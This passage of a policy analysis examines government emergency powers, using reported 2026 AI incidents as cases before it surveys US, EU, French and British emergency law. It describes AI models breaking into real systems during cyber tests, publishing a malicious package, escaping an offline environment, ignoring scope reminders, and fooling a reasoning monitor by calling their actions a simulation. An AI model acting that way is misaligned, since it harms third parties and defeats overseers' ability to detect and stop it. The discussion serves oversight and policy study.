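Robot Insurgency, the RAND game closest to an AI takeover, left out most rivals, with nobody playing a judge, a member of Congress or the head of an AI company. Real companies would have their own plans, and Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that AI companies were preparing for the aftermath of a major event. Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026) names Anthropic and OpenAI among them and describes the most likely disaster they have in mind as a cyberattack that could, for example, knock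 out banking or the internet. An official with a weak legal argument would probably face a company that had already rehearsed its response.

A few changes would make these exercises a much better test of whether time pressure leads to takeovers. Organisers could give every group the same incident but tell a random half that the harm becomes irreversible in six hours and the other half that it takes six weeks. They could add players for the developer, a court and a rival agency. They could also set a final turn six months later, when most of the danger has passed and the players must decide which orders to keep.

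If RAND had divided its 52 runs equally between the two deadlines, each would have had only 26. By the usual statistical standards, that is enough to detect only a large effect, such as takeovers in 84 percent of the urgent games and 50 percent of the others. But the final turn would be useful even without a statistical comparison, because players would have to write down who can end each order before anyone has to rely on it.

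## AI incidents and government interventions so far

During 2026, AI models broke into real organisations' computers, sent the police a false tip and got around limits on government websites, mostly while their developers were testing them. That year the US government asked one developer to hold back a model, offered to review other models before release, and tried to cut a developer off from government business, but it did not take over any developer's operations.

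### Timings of the 2026 incidents

Several of the break-ins happened during a common type of cybersecurity test, in which a tester hides a piece of data on a simulated network and asks a model to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that one model stole credentials and got into a company's live database. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A third broke into a company's application and stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

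The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports an incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, in which an agent being tested broke into several outside computers over five days, apparently looking for the test answers.

Other incidents were smaller. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, and it submitted a tip on a Philadelphia police website saying it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in two more OpenAI cases, an agent got around restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal and a research model contacted an outside chatbot from an environment meant to be offline.

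In the table, "by" marks the latest possible date. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute.

| Incident | Began | Detected | Ended | Disclosed | Outside response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | With the test run | September 9 | METR investigation |
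| Three other Claude models break into three organisations | April onwards | July 23–24 | With each test run | July 30 | METR investigation |
| OpenAI agent on Australian Medicare portal | June | By September | By September | September | Authorities told in September |
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | July | By July 21 | After five days | July 21 | US Senate investigation |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | July 18 | By October 7 | Filed as spam | October 9 | Police statement |
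| Claude Mythos 5 acts outside the limits of an AISI test | By August 4 | By August 4 | By August 4 | August 4 | AISI's own report |
| OpenAI research model contacts an outside chatbot | September 20 | Within 15 minutes | Under 3 hours later | Within a week | None needed to stop it |

The delays range from minutes to months. OpenAI's monitoring detected the September case within minutes, but Anthropic took between six and eight months to find the January break-in. Philadelphia's police learned of the false tip 81 days after it arrived. Anthropic may have spent some of that time investigating what it already knew, but the delay was the same for the police.

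### Detection and execution

Each run in Anthropic's break-ins involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and all of them had finished before anyone at Anthropic noticed. By then, even an official with unlimited power to stop the model could not have prevented the break-ins.

Overseers could have had much longer to intervene. Anthropic later published a timeline of the run in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded the malicious package. The model had settled on its plan by about action 69 of 1,881 but did not publish the package until about action 1,395, so roughly 70 percent of the run lay between the plan and the harm. If the actions were evenly spaced, that gap lasted between 7 and 24 hours.

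OpenAI's published target is to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity reaching its monitoring system, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), and its Control Room halts output within 35 seconds of a decision. At those speeds, somebody would have had at least six hours to decide whether to stop Mythos 5. That is enough time to call a regulator or an on-call judge, but not enough for a panel that needs three days.

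The September 20 incident involved a different failure. OpenAI's system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it 3 minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for about two and a half hours after the acknowledgment, until someone stopped it by hand.

If the harm in that case would have become irreversible after three hours, and carrying out the stop took the full two and a half hours, the window for deciding was 180 − 15 − 150 = 15 minutes. With a working 35-second stop, it would have been about 164 minutes. Some of the delay may have been indecision, or a belief that the automatic stop had worked, in which case the window was longer than 15 minutes and OpenAI's staff let it pass. Either way, no regulator or court was delaying them.

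Delays in getting authority to act were therefore not the main holdup in any incident with a published sequence of events. This is limited evidence, because nobody needed official authority to act. The models ran on the developers' own machines or a contractor's, and a developer needs no one's permission to stop its own test. If a model had left copies on other people's computers, somebody would have needed a legal right to access those computers and delete the copies, and getting that right would have added to the response time.

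Monitoring can also fail in ways that faster detection would not fix. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the old incidents, the live monitors that block actions reliably caught the behaviour. But a type of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning described everything as a simulation and the monitor treated that as true.

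OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face break-in on July 21 prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic began on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had found three incidents by July 24. They had gone unnoticed for up to three and a half months. If Anthropic had found the January incident at the time, it would probably have fixed the faulty test environments before April, since the same outside firm built all of them. A rule requiring prompt reports to other developers, which is the weakest step an overseer can take, might have prevented more harm than a power to shut models down.

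### Who stopped the models

Developers stopped some of the incidents, but several ended largely without anyone deciding to stop them. The run in which Mythos 5 published its package ended because the session timed out while the model was preparing another one. By then, the package registry's automated security had removed the first package from public view. It did so after about an hour, long before the developer knew anything was wrong and without a request from any official. The Philadelphia tip never reached the police because the website marked it as spam and did not forward it.

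The research model that stopped by itself is a less reassuring case. When Anthropic reran parts of that incident, the model kept attacking in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Telling a model to stop is also unreliable. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. A regulator's stop order has to reach the people who control the machines, because passing it to the model would not be enough.

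AISI's case is unusual because the overseer was running the test. It shows that even inspection, a modest power, can cause an incident when the inspector gives a capable model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 this access, as was its normal practice at the time, and that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the test that affected real people and organisations. AISI published its own report on August 4 and has since stopped enabling internet access by default in such tests.

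### Pauses by the companies

Developers also stopped work more broadly. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might cross OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk. After the September 20 escape, OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI resumed this work on October 1 but decided not to continue training the model involved in the escape.

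Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several lesser problems, such as models submitting sensitive forms on real websites. The company suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

These pauses were quick, and some were fairly costly to the companies. They were similar in scope to the grounding of the 737 MAX. But the FAA decided when that aircraft could fly again, whereas OpenAI set its own conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. OpenAI could have restarted after a day, and no outsider would have had the power to object.

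A pause by one company also gives its rivals time to catch up, so developers have some reason to slow down together. But competition law usually treats an agreement among rivals to produce less as harmful. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development, and that this helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Companies that want a joint pause may therefore want a government to order or approve it, which could increase state involvement even if no official wants more power.

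### What outsiders could check

Almost everything known about these incidents came from the developers, and their first accounts were not always right. On July 30, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than failures of the models' values. On September 9, it withdrew much of that assessment after finding that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. It also regretted having made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. A regulator who acted on the first report would have ordered better network controls and might have required no changes to the model until the correction six weeks later.

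Anthropic deserves some credit for correcting itself in public. It also signed an agreement giving METR wide access to records and permission to hear confidential information from staff. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides consent. This contract lets METR inspect Anthropic, and METR can embarrass the company with what it finds, but it has no power to forbid anything.

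A government inspector would have struggled to find these incidents by ordinary sampling. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six that involved attacks on real systems. An inspector who picked 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing any of the six. Anthropic's wider search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, and a first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review. Anthropic used Claude for that review, which would have taken about 400 people a full year at five minutes per transcript.

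A regulator could do the same with a model from another developer, or with one of its own choosing, but it would need the transcripts, the computing power and staff who know what to look for. Without them, it would be in the same position as Japan's nuclear regulator in 2011, which had the legal lead but could contribute very little.

TechSpot reports that Transluce, an outside research organisation, linked an attempted break-in at the US Education Department's civil rights website to OpenAI agents. OpenAI has not confirmed the link, and the department found no evidence of damage. Most other disclosures depended on companies being willing to search their own records and publish what they found. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six reports that OpenAI released in September under a disclosure framework it had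 written itself. A company that never searched its records would have nothing to report and would look safer than one that did.

### Requests and voluntary review

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and said it was too powerful to release widely without security risks. That spring the White House asked the company to hold back a wider release. No federal statute required a developer to get permission before releasing a model, so the request had no legal force of its own.

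If Anthropic would otherwise have gone ahead, the request had the same effect as a stop order. But the company already had reasons for caution, so there is no good way to tell whose choice would have prevailed if the two sides had disagreed. A developer that sells to the government and expects regulation may agree to much of what the government asks, much as TEPCO's head office tried to do what it thought the prime minister wanted.

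Informal requests also avoid the usual safeguards. A company that agrees has no order to challenge in court, other companies cannot read the terms, and the request has no expiry date. But requests are quick and leave the company free to refuse, and a government without the power to order a stop has few other ways to raise a serious concern. The lack of outside review of the reasons for a request matters more the longer it remains in effect.

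In June, a presidential order set up voluntary review of models before release. A president can tell federal agencies to offer such a review, but needs a statute or a contract to make a private company accept it. The review also comes at a late stage, whereas the break-ins happened during testing, before or apart from any public release. To catch a similar incident, a reviewer would need the test records and would have to start well before the developer had a finished product.

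The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order on September 29 replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The administration's Super Intelligence Force faces a December 31 deadline for outside auditors. Auditors would also belong in the inspection step. How much they achieve will depend on whether a developer can turn them away, whether they see raw records or the company's summary, and who receives their findings. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays, and who reports only to the developer, would add little to what METR already does.

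In the incidents that touched government websites, the federal government mostly received information. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. The Senate's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is a stronger way to get information, because a congressional committee can compel testimony and documents, but the committee can't tell OpenAI how to run its tests.

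### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government came closest to dictating a developer's decisions in a contract dispute that involved no AI accident. Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon under terms that ruled out its use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose and gave Anthropic until late February to agree. Officials threatened to cancel the contract, label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the model on the Pentagon's terms.

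After Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon applied the supply-chain label. The label was based on procurement laws meant to keep out suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage government systems. It threatened Anthropic's business with military contractors as well as with the Pentagon.

On March 26 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the label and the president's instruction, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. But in April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different procurement law. Court review was available and fast, with the first ruling coming about four weeks after the dispute became public, compared with almost seven years for AIG's shareholders.

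The Pentagon's supporters can reasonably say that a buyer may choose its terms, and that elected officials, not a company, should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. A customer who ends a contract hasn't taken control of anything. The threatened use of the Defense Production Act was different because it would have removed Anthropic's option to refuse. It would have been a direction order, one of the steps from reporting to replacement.

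The Pentagon was acting as a customer that wanted fewer restrictions on the model's use, so this was not a case of an overseer moving from constraining a developer to commanding it. It does show that a government can try to command an AI developer without an emergency, and that officials who lack a suitable power may use an unsuitable one. The Pentagon also set the deadline itself, and nothing irreversible would have happened the day after it passed.

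### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 mainly lets the president make companies produce things. The president can require a company to accept a government order and fill it before other customers' orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. Wilfully refusing to comply is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine or a year in prison. In March 2020, President Trump used the Act to direct General Motors to make ventilators.

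In the invented freight incident, the president could probably use this power to make a cloud company or a security firm put the clean-up ahead of its other work. This would give the president command over a particular task, and it could happen within a day. Few other existing powers would help as much with copies that had already escaped.

Using the Act to stop a model would be much harder. Companies can normally reject an order for something they do not supply, and no developer sells the shutdown of its own model. The allocation power might let officials move computer chips away from a training run. But the Act restricts the use of this power over civilian markets, and a developer would argue that Congress wrote the Act to increase supply, not to halt a product. The Pentagon's threat raised the related and still unsettled question of whether a model without its maker's restrictions is the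 same product that the maker sells.

The Act also supports weaker steps. President Biden relied on it in a 2023 executive order that required developers to report on the training and safety testing of their largest models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Another part of the Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. This part might cover a joint pause after a serious incident, though that would be a new use. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it.

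### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

To use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. The president can then block, regulate or "direct and compel" dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

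The International Emergency Economic Powers Act could be powerful against a foreign developer. Within hours, the government could freeze the developer's American assets and forbid American cloud companies to serve it. The Act is poorly suited to an incident at an American company because it covers threats from abroad. If a model trained in California escapes to computers in Ohio, the threat has no obvious foreign source. A lawyer might point to the developer's foreign investors or to copies running abroad, and officials have stretched old statutes before. The Supreme Court has recently been less willing to allow this, ruling in February 2026 that the Act does not authorise tariffs.

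The Act also exempts informational materials. Federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, could argue that they are information too. The president can take ownership of foreign property under the Act only during armed hostilities or after an attack. Even read broadly, the Act lets the president cut off a company but not manage it.

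### The EU's AI Act

The European Union has the most direct power to stop an AI model. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, with powers that escalate from gathering information to requesting a recall. It can demand documents and access to a model for evaluation. It can also request that the developer reduce a serious risk, restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. Although these are called requests, a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

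The Act also handles urgency sensibly. A developer normally gets at least ten working days to be heard before the Commission decides. If the matter is too urgent for that, the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The Swiss government in 2023 and the army in Hawaii had no comparable duty to review their measures afterwards.

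Yet the Act would have done little about most of the 2026 incidents. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. It does cover tests in real-world conditions, but that provision is written for planned trials, not for a simulation that turns out to be connected to the internet. The Commission cannot delete copies from a company's computers, replace a developer's managers or tell its engineers what to do each day. Withdrawing a model from sale in Europe would not stop a copy already running there, or a test in California. The Act also excludes military and national security uses.

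### Reports and search warrants

Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can fine companies that fail to report, but the law gives it no power to stop a model. The law's definition of an incident mostly requires a death, an injury or signs of catastrophic risk, so it may not have covered the 2026 break-ins.

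American investigators have one fairly well-tested way to act on other people's computers. In April 2021 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed hackers' tools from hundreds of private email servers, under a warrant from a federal court in Texas and without first asking the owners. A similar warrant might let the FBI delete copies of an escaped model. A judge must approve the warrant before the FBI acts but can do so within hours, and the warrant is limited in scope and duration. The FBI would probably have to learn from the developer where the copies were and how to remove them safely.

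### Bargaining, weak capacity or early collapse

None of the three marks of collapse appears in the government's response to the AI incidents. Developers kept making the operating decisions, no orders escaped review, and the government took no control that it would have to hand back. The request about Mythos comes closest to causing concern because nobody can challenge it and it has no end date, but the company may have agreed with it anyway, so it is weak evidence of a takeover.

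Much of the rest is ordinary bargaining. The government wants access and caution, developers want contracts and light regulation, and each side makes concessions. The Pentagon dispute was also bargaining until officials applied a label designed for saboteurs.

The incidents themselves look more like a problem of too little state capacity. Australian authorities learned of a June incident in September. Philadelphia's police had the evidence in their own website's records for 81 days without knowing what it was. No American agency could have ordered a developer to search its logs after July 21, and Anthropic did so voluntarily. In defense of the present arrangement, the companies did search, disclose and pause, and a regulator might have been slower. But the conduct of two developers in one year is no assurance that a developer would do the same if it were short of money or had just caused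 something it would rather hide.

The low stakes limit what can be concluded about emergencies. Nobody died, the public was not frightened, and a month's delay did little harm, so officials had little reason to take over. Fukushima and AIG looked different because waiting was plainly dangerous. Companies might also be less open when a disclosure could bankrupt them.

If a severe AI incident happened under present law, American officials could ask the developer to stop, and it probably would. If it refused, or if stopping was not enough, they would have to choose among a production statute, a sanctions statute, a search warrant and whatever leverage their contracts gave them. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would give officials powers meant for such incidents. Unless one becomes law, officials would probably stretch the closest existing statute, as the Federal Reserve did with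 AIG.

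## The record of time limits, legislative votes and courts

Most emergency powers come with a formal limit, usually an expiry date, a vote in the legislature or a right to go to court. Expiry dates have worked poorly where the official using the power could also renew it, and better where extending it required a new law. Courts have occasionally made a government give up control within weeks, but they have often ruled only after the disputed order had expired.

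### National emergencies in the United States

President Carter declared a national emergency in November 1979, after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. Iran freed the hostages in January 1981, yet every president since has renewed the emergency (Little, 2025), and by the end of 2025 it had lasted 46 years. It is the oldest emergency still in force, but 25 have lasted ten years or more, according to figures in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*. Little puts the number in force at around 40 in January 2025, when President Trump's second term began. Trump has declared more since then, and The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives a total of 48.

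An emergency can last for years without being an abuse. Most of these emergencies support economic sanctions, because presidents can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act only while a declared emergency exists. A president who let the Iran emergency lapse would lose the legal basis for some sanctions, even if nothing urgent was happening. Presidents therefore renew it every year to keep the sanctions, and the notice has become routine.

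The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress end an emergency by a simple majority vote in each house, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case, that Congress can take binding action of this kind only by passing a bill and sending it to the president. Congress amended the Act to comply in 1985. The president can now veto a resolution ending an emergency, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each house to override the veto.

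The Act also requires each house to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency. Neither house held a vote until 2019, by which time the Iran emergency alone should have led to nearly 80 meetings. That year President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border to pay for a wall after Congress had refused most of the money. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate voted 59 to 41 to do the same. Trump vetoed the resolution, and a House vote to override him got 248 votes, 38 short of two-thirds. Under the original Act, the first two votes would have ended the emergency.

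Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency this way in April 2023, with President Biden's signature. Biden had already planned to end it on May 11, so the vote shortened an emergency of more than three years by about a month.

Legislators can also avoid such votes. The Act gives a House committee 15 calendar days to report a resolution ending an emergency. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule that no remaining day of that year's session would count as a calendar day for resolutions on the emergency behind new tariffs on Canada and Mexico.

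### Ninety-day orders for power plants

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the US energy secretary order a power plant to run during an emergency, such as a sudden shortage of electricity. In 2015, Congress limited orders that might conflict with environmental rules to 90 days. The Energy Department may renew such an order for as long as it considers necessary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*.

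Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, planned to close its coal-fired J.H. Campbell plant on May 31, 2025. State regulators and MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, had approved the closure and the replacement capacity. Eight days before the planned closure, Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued a direction order that overrode the company's decision and required the plant to stay available. He has renewed the order six times, and the latest renewal runs until February 12, 2027, 630 days after the first order.

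The department has treated other closing plants the same way. By the end of November 2026 it had kept seven plants open past their planned closure. Its orders had reached 26 expiry dates, and it had renewed the order each time. The orders appear in the Department of Energy's *2025 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2025), *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) and later press releases, including *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida* (2026).

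The same department let its orders expire when the emergency was a storm. During severe winter weather in January 2026, it issued 15 orders, each after a grid operator or utility applied for one. It extended five of them once and none twice, and the last expired on February 14. One likely reason is that these orders depended on requests from outside the department. But storms also end on their own, while a shortage of power plants can last for years. The department has also renewed its orders for Puerto Rico's fragile grid six times.

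Wright's stated reasons for keeping Campbell open changed as he renewed the order. The first order relied partly on a warning from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the grid, that the region faced elevated risk in the summer of 2025. NERC lowered its rating to normal for the summer of 2026, without counting the plants under emergency orders as available supply. By then the department was describing an emergency likely to continue "in subsequent years", as The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026) points out.

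The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-39* (2026) reasonably argues that a coal plant is hard to restart once its workers, contracts and permits are gone, and cites a NERC forecast of high risk in the region over the next five years. The department concludes that such a plant must keep running "so long as the Secretary determines a shortage exists and is likely to persist". Under that test, the 90-day limit has almost no effect. A five-year forecast also leaves time for ordinary planning, and Consumers Energy had announced the closure in 2021.

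It is unclear how much the orders have helped. In the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026), Wright credits the policy with preventing blackouts and probably saving lives. Campbell generated about 1.43 million megawatt-hours from January to May 2026, roughly 28 percent of what it could have produced at full power. But Howland (2026) reports in *How much electricity are 202(c) power plants producing?* that two of the six plants ordered to stay open in 2025 produced nothing in the first quarter of 2026. Walton (2026) reports in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* that Consumers Energy has spent more than $300 million keeping Campbell open. The company joined the court case to protect its right to recover this money from electricity customers, so it had little reason to fight the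 orders.

### France and Israel

President Hollande declared a state of emergency in France on the night of the Paris attacks of November 13, 2015, under a 1955 law that allowed it to last 12 days. Only an act of parliament could extend it, and parliament extended it six times.

| Extension voted | New end date | National Assembly vote | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | February 2016 | 551 to 6 | 98.9% |
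| February 2016 | May 2016 | 212 to 31 | 87.2% |
| May 2016 | July 2016 | 46 to 20 | 69.7% |
| July 2016 | January 2017 | 489 to 26 | 95.0% |
| December 2016 | July 2017 | 288 to 32 | 90.0% |
| July 2017 | November 1, 2017 | 137 to 13 | 91.3% |

On July 14, 2016, eight months into the emergency, Hollande said he would let it expire later that month. That night a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament then voted for the longest extension yet. Few deputies would have wanted to explain a vote against it if another attack had followed.

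The votes still had some effect. In May 2016 parliament dropped the power to search homes without a judge's approval, but restored it after the Nice attack.

In 2017, shortly before the emergency ended, the French parliament put several of its powers into an ordinary statute, including restrictions on suspects' movements, security perimeters and the closure of places of worship. Johnson (2026), in *Permanent Emergency*, concludes that the emergency ended more in form than in substance. The statute's main powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but parliament extended them and then made them permanent in 2021. The courts were not much of a check either. The highest administrative court announced that judges should apply the strictest standard of review to emergency measures, but Johnson cites an analysis that found they applied a lower standard to nearly half of them.

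Israel has been under a state of emergency since 1948, and its parliament now votes each year on whether to extend it. Some Israeli laws and orders are valid only during an emergency, so ending it would also end them. As with American sanctions, tying other laws to an emergency makes it harder for a legislature to let the emergency lapse, even if most members think the danger has passed.

Johnson offers Germany as a partial counterexample, because its constitution defines several kinds of emergency and gives the legislature the main role in ending them. But Germany has never declared the most serious kind, a state of defence, so the rules for ending one are untested.

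### Limits that held

On September 18, 2008, three days after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) banned short selling of 799 financial stocks. The securities law behind the order limited it to 10 business days, which the SEC could extend to no more than 30 calendar days in total. The SEC extended the ban once, until three business days after Congress passed the bank rescue law, and the ban ended on October 8.

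A longer ban would have needed ordinary rulemaking or a new statute. The law did not let the SEC continue the order for as long as it saw a danger, so the SEC could not easily make the argument that the Energy Department made about Campbell. But this was a fairly easy test, because Congress had just agreed to support the banks and many traders thought the ban was doing harm. Later that year, the SEC's chairman said that the commission would not impose the ban again, given what it had since learned.

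The SEC did keep part of its emergency policy. A separate order from the same week required brokers to deliver shares on time, and the SEC made this requirement permanent in July 2009, after inviting public comments. France also made emergency measures permanent, but its government already had the powers while parliament debated them, so deputies who voted no were voting to take powers away from the police.

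Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 has some of the tightest time limits in any democracy. Ministers can make emergency regulations on almost any subject if existing law is not enough. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers can then make new ones, but Parliament must approve those too. Parliament can amend or cancel the regulations at any time.

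No British government used the emergency powers in the Civil Contingencies Act in its first two decades. In the Covid-19 pandemic, ministers based the lockdown on a 1984 public health law, and Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in four days. Most of the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act expired after two years. Strict limits in one law may lead ministers to choose another, so the Civil Contingencies Act is not good evidence that tight limits work. The Act's drafters can fairly reply that ministers asked Parliament for new powers partly because they found the existing emergency law too constraining, and that Parliament at least got to set the terms.

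### The arithmetic of renewal

Suppose an order lasts T days, and each time it runs out there is a probability p that someone renews it. The order always gets a first term. It gets a second with probability p, a third with probability p², and so on. The expected number of terms is 1 + p + p² + …, which equals 1/(1 − p), so:

expected duration = T / (1 − p)

The table gives the expected duration in days. The probabilities are illustrative, not estimates for any country.

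| Length of each term | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60 | 150 | 600 |
| 90 days | 180 | 450 | 1,800 |
| 365 days | 730 | 1,825 | 7,300 |

If a 90-day emergency order has a 50 percent chance of renewal each time it expires, it lasts 180 days on average. If the chance is 95 percent, the average is 1,800 days, or almost five years. Cutting the term to 30 days would still leave an average of 600 days at that rate. A one-year order with a 50 percent chance of renewal would last two years on average, much less than the 90-day order with a 95 percent chance.

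The formula assumes that p stays the same when the term changes, which overstates the effect of shortening the term. Less can change in 30 days than in 90, so a shorter term should make each renewal more likely. For example, an honest official might renew an order only while the danger continues. If the danger is equally likely to end on any day and lasts 300 days on average, the order would last an average of about 347 days with 90-day terms and 315 with 30-day terms, so cutting the term by two-thirds would end the order only about a month earlier.

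The power plant orders were renewed 26 times out of 26, which fits a very high value of p. If each renewal had a 90 percent chance, a run that long would happen only about 6 percent of the time. This calculation treats the renewals as independent, but they were not, because the same secretary made all of them for similar reasons.

Who must renew an order therefore matters more than how long each term lasts. Whoever uses the power is usually the worst choice to renew it. But France and Israel show that a separate body may still approve renewals, especially if its members expect to be blamed for whatever happens after a refusal. A short term mainly makes somebody decide regularly, which achieves little if that person has no reason to refuse.

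### Rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman set out the details of his proposal for rising majorities in 2004, writing about terrorist attacks on the United States. Under the proposal, the president could act alone for a week or two while Congress assembled. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two months. The next two months would need 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and every later renewal 80 percent.

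Under Ackerman's proposal, 51 members of a 100-member chamber could keep the emergency going at first, but after about six and a half months any 21 could end it. Ackerman expected fear to fade faster among some legislators than others, and he wanted the sceptics' votes to count for more as time passed. A government that needed powers for longer would have to propose and defend ordinary legislation.

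The French votes allow a rough test of Ackerman's rule. Only the third extension would have missed his thresholds, with 69.7 percent in favour when it needed 70. Only 66 of 577 deputies voted for or against it, and the government would surely have summoned more if the result had been in doubt. The later extensions all had at least 90 percent. Ackerman would have required more frequent votes than France held, perhaps a dozen over the two years, and one of those might have failed. Even so, his rule would probably have changed little in France, because nearly every party supported the emergency.

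Adrian Vermeule, who wrote with Posner about politics as the real check on presidents, called Ackerman's plan self-defeating. Ackerman wanted new rules because he thought frightened legislators and judges give way to the executive. But legislators would have to adopt the rules, and legislators and judges would have to enforce them during the next scare. If they could do that, the rules would be much less necessary. The plan is also legally weak because Ackerman proposed an ordinary statute, which a later Congress can generally repeal by simple majority, including its 80 percent vote requirement.

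This criticism is strong, but it assumes that people are equally frightened at all times. Congress could adopt the rules in a calm year, and repealing them in a crisis would take an open vote that opponents could attack. The rules can therefore make an extension politically riskier, even if they cannot prevent one.

Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge made a different objection. They doubted that anyone can neatly separate emergencies from normal times, particularly when the threat is terrorism, which may never clearly end. Ackerman would have let the government detain people for some weeks without the usual evidence and compensate the innocent afterwards. Tribe and Gudridge worried that this would make the detentions look legitimate and excuse officials from justifying each one. They preferred to keep applying ordinary constitutional law, with courts judging what the danger permits. The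 American rulings on power plants and tariffs suggest that courts can do this, though often slowly.

South Africa's constitution contains a version of Ackerman's rule. A state of emergency lasts 21 days, the first extension needs a majority of the National Assembly, and every later one needs 60 percent. When Covid-19 arrived in March 2020, the government instead declared a "national state of disaster" under an ordinary statute that let a minister extend it month by month, and this lasted until April 2022. The disaster law did not allow the government to suspend constitutional rights, and courts continued to review its measures. But the case still supports Vermeule's suspicion that a government will look for a way around a rule it finds inconvenient. Rising majorities would work much better if legislators applied the same renewal rule to every statute that confers similar powers.

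### Courts that ruled later

The American courts' quickest major ruling against an emergency takeover ended President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952. On April 8, during the Korean War, Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The secretary told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. A federal judge ruled against the seizure three weeks later, but an appeals court suspended the ruling. On June 2 the Supreme Court held 6 to 3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had no authority to seize the mills. He returned them the same day, 55 days after taking them.

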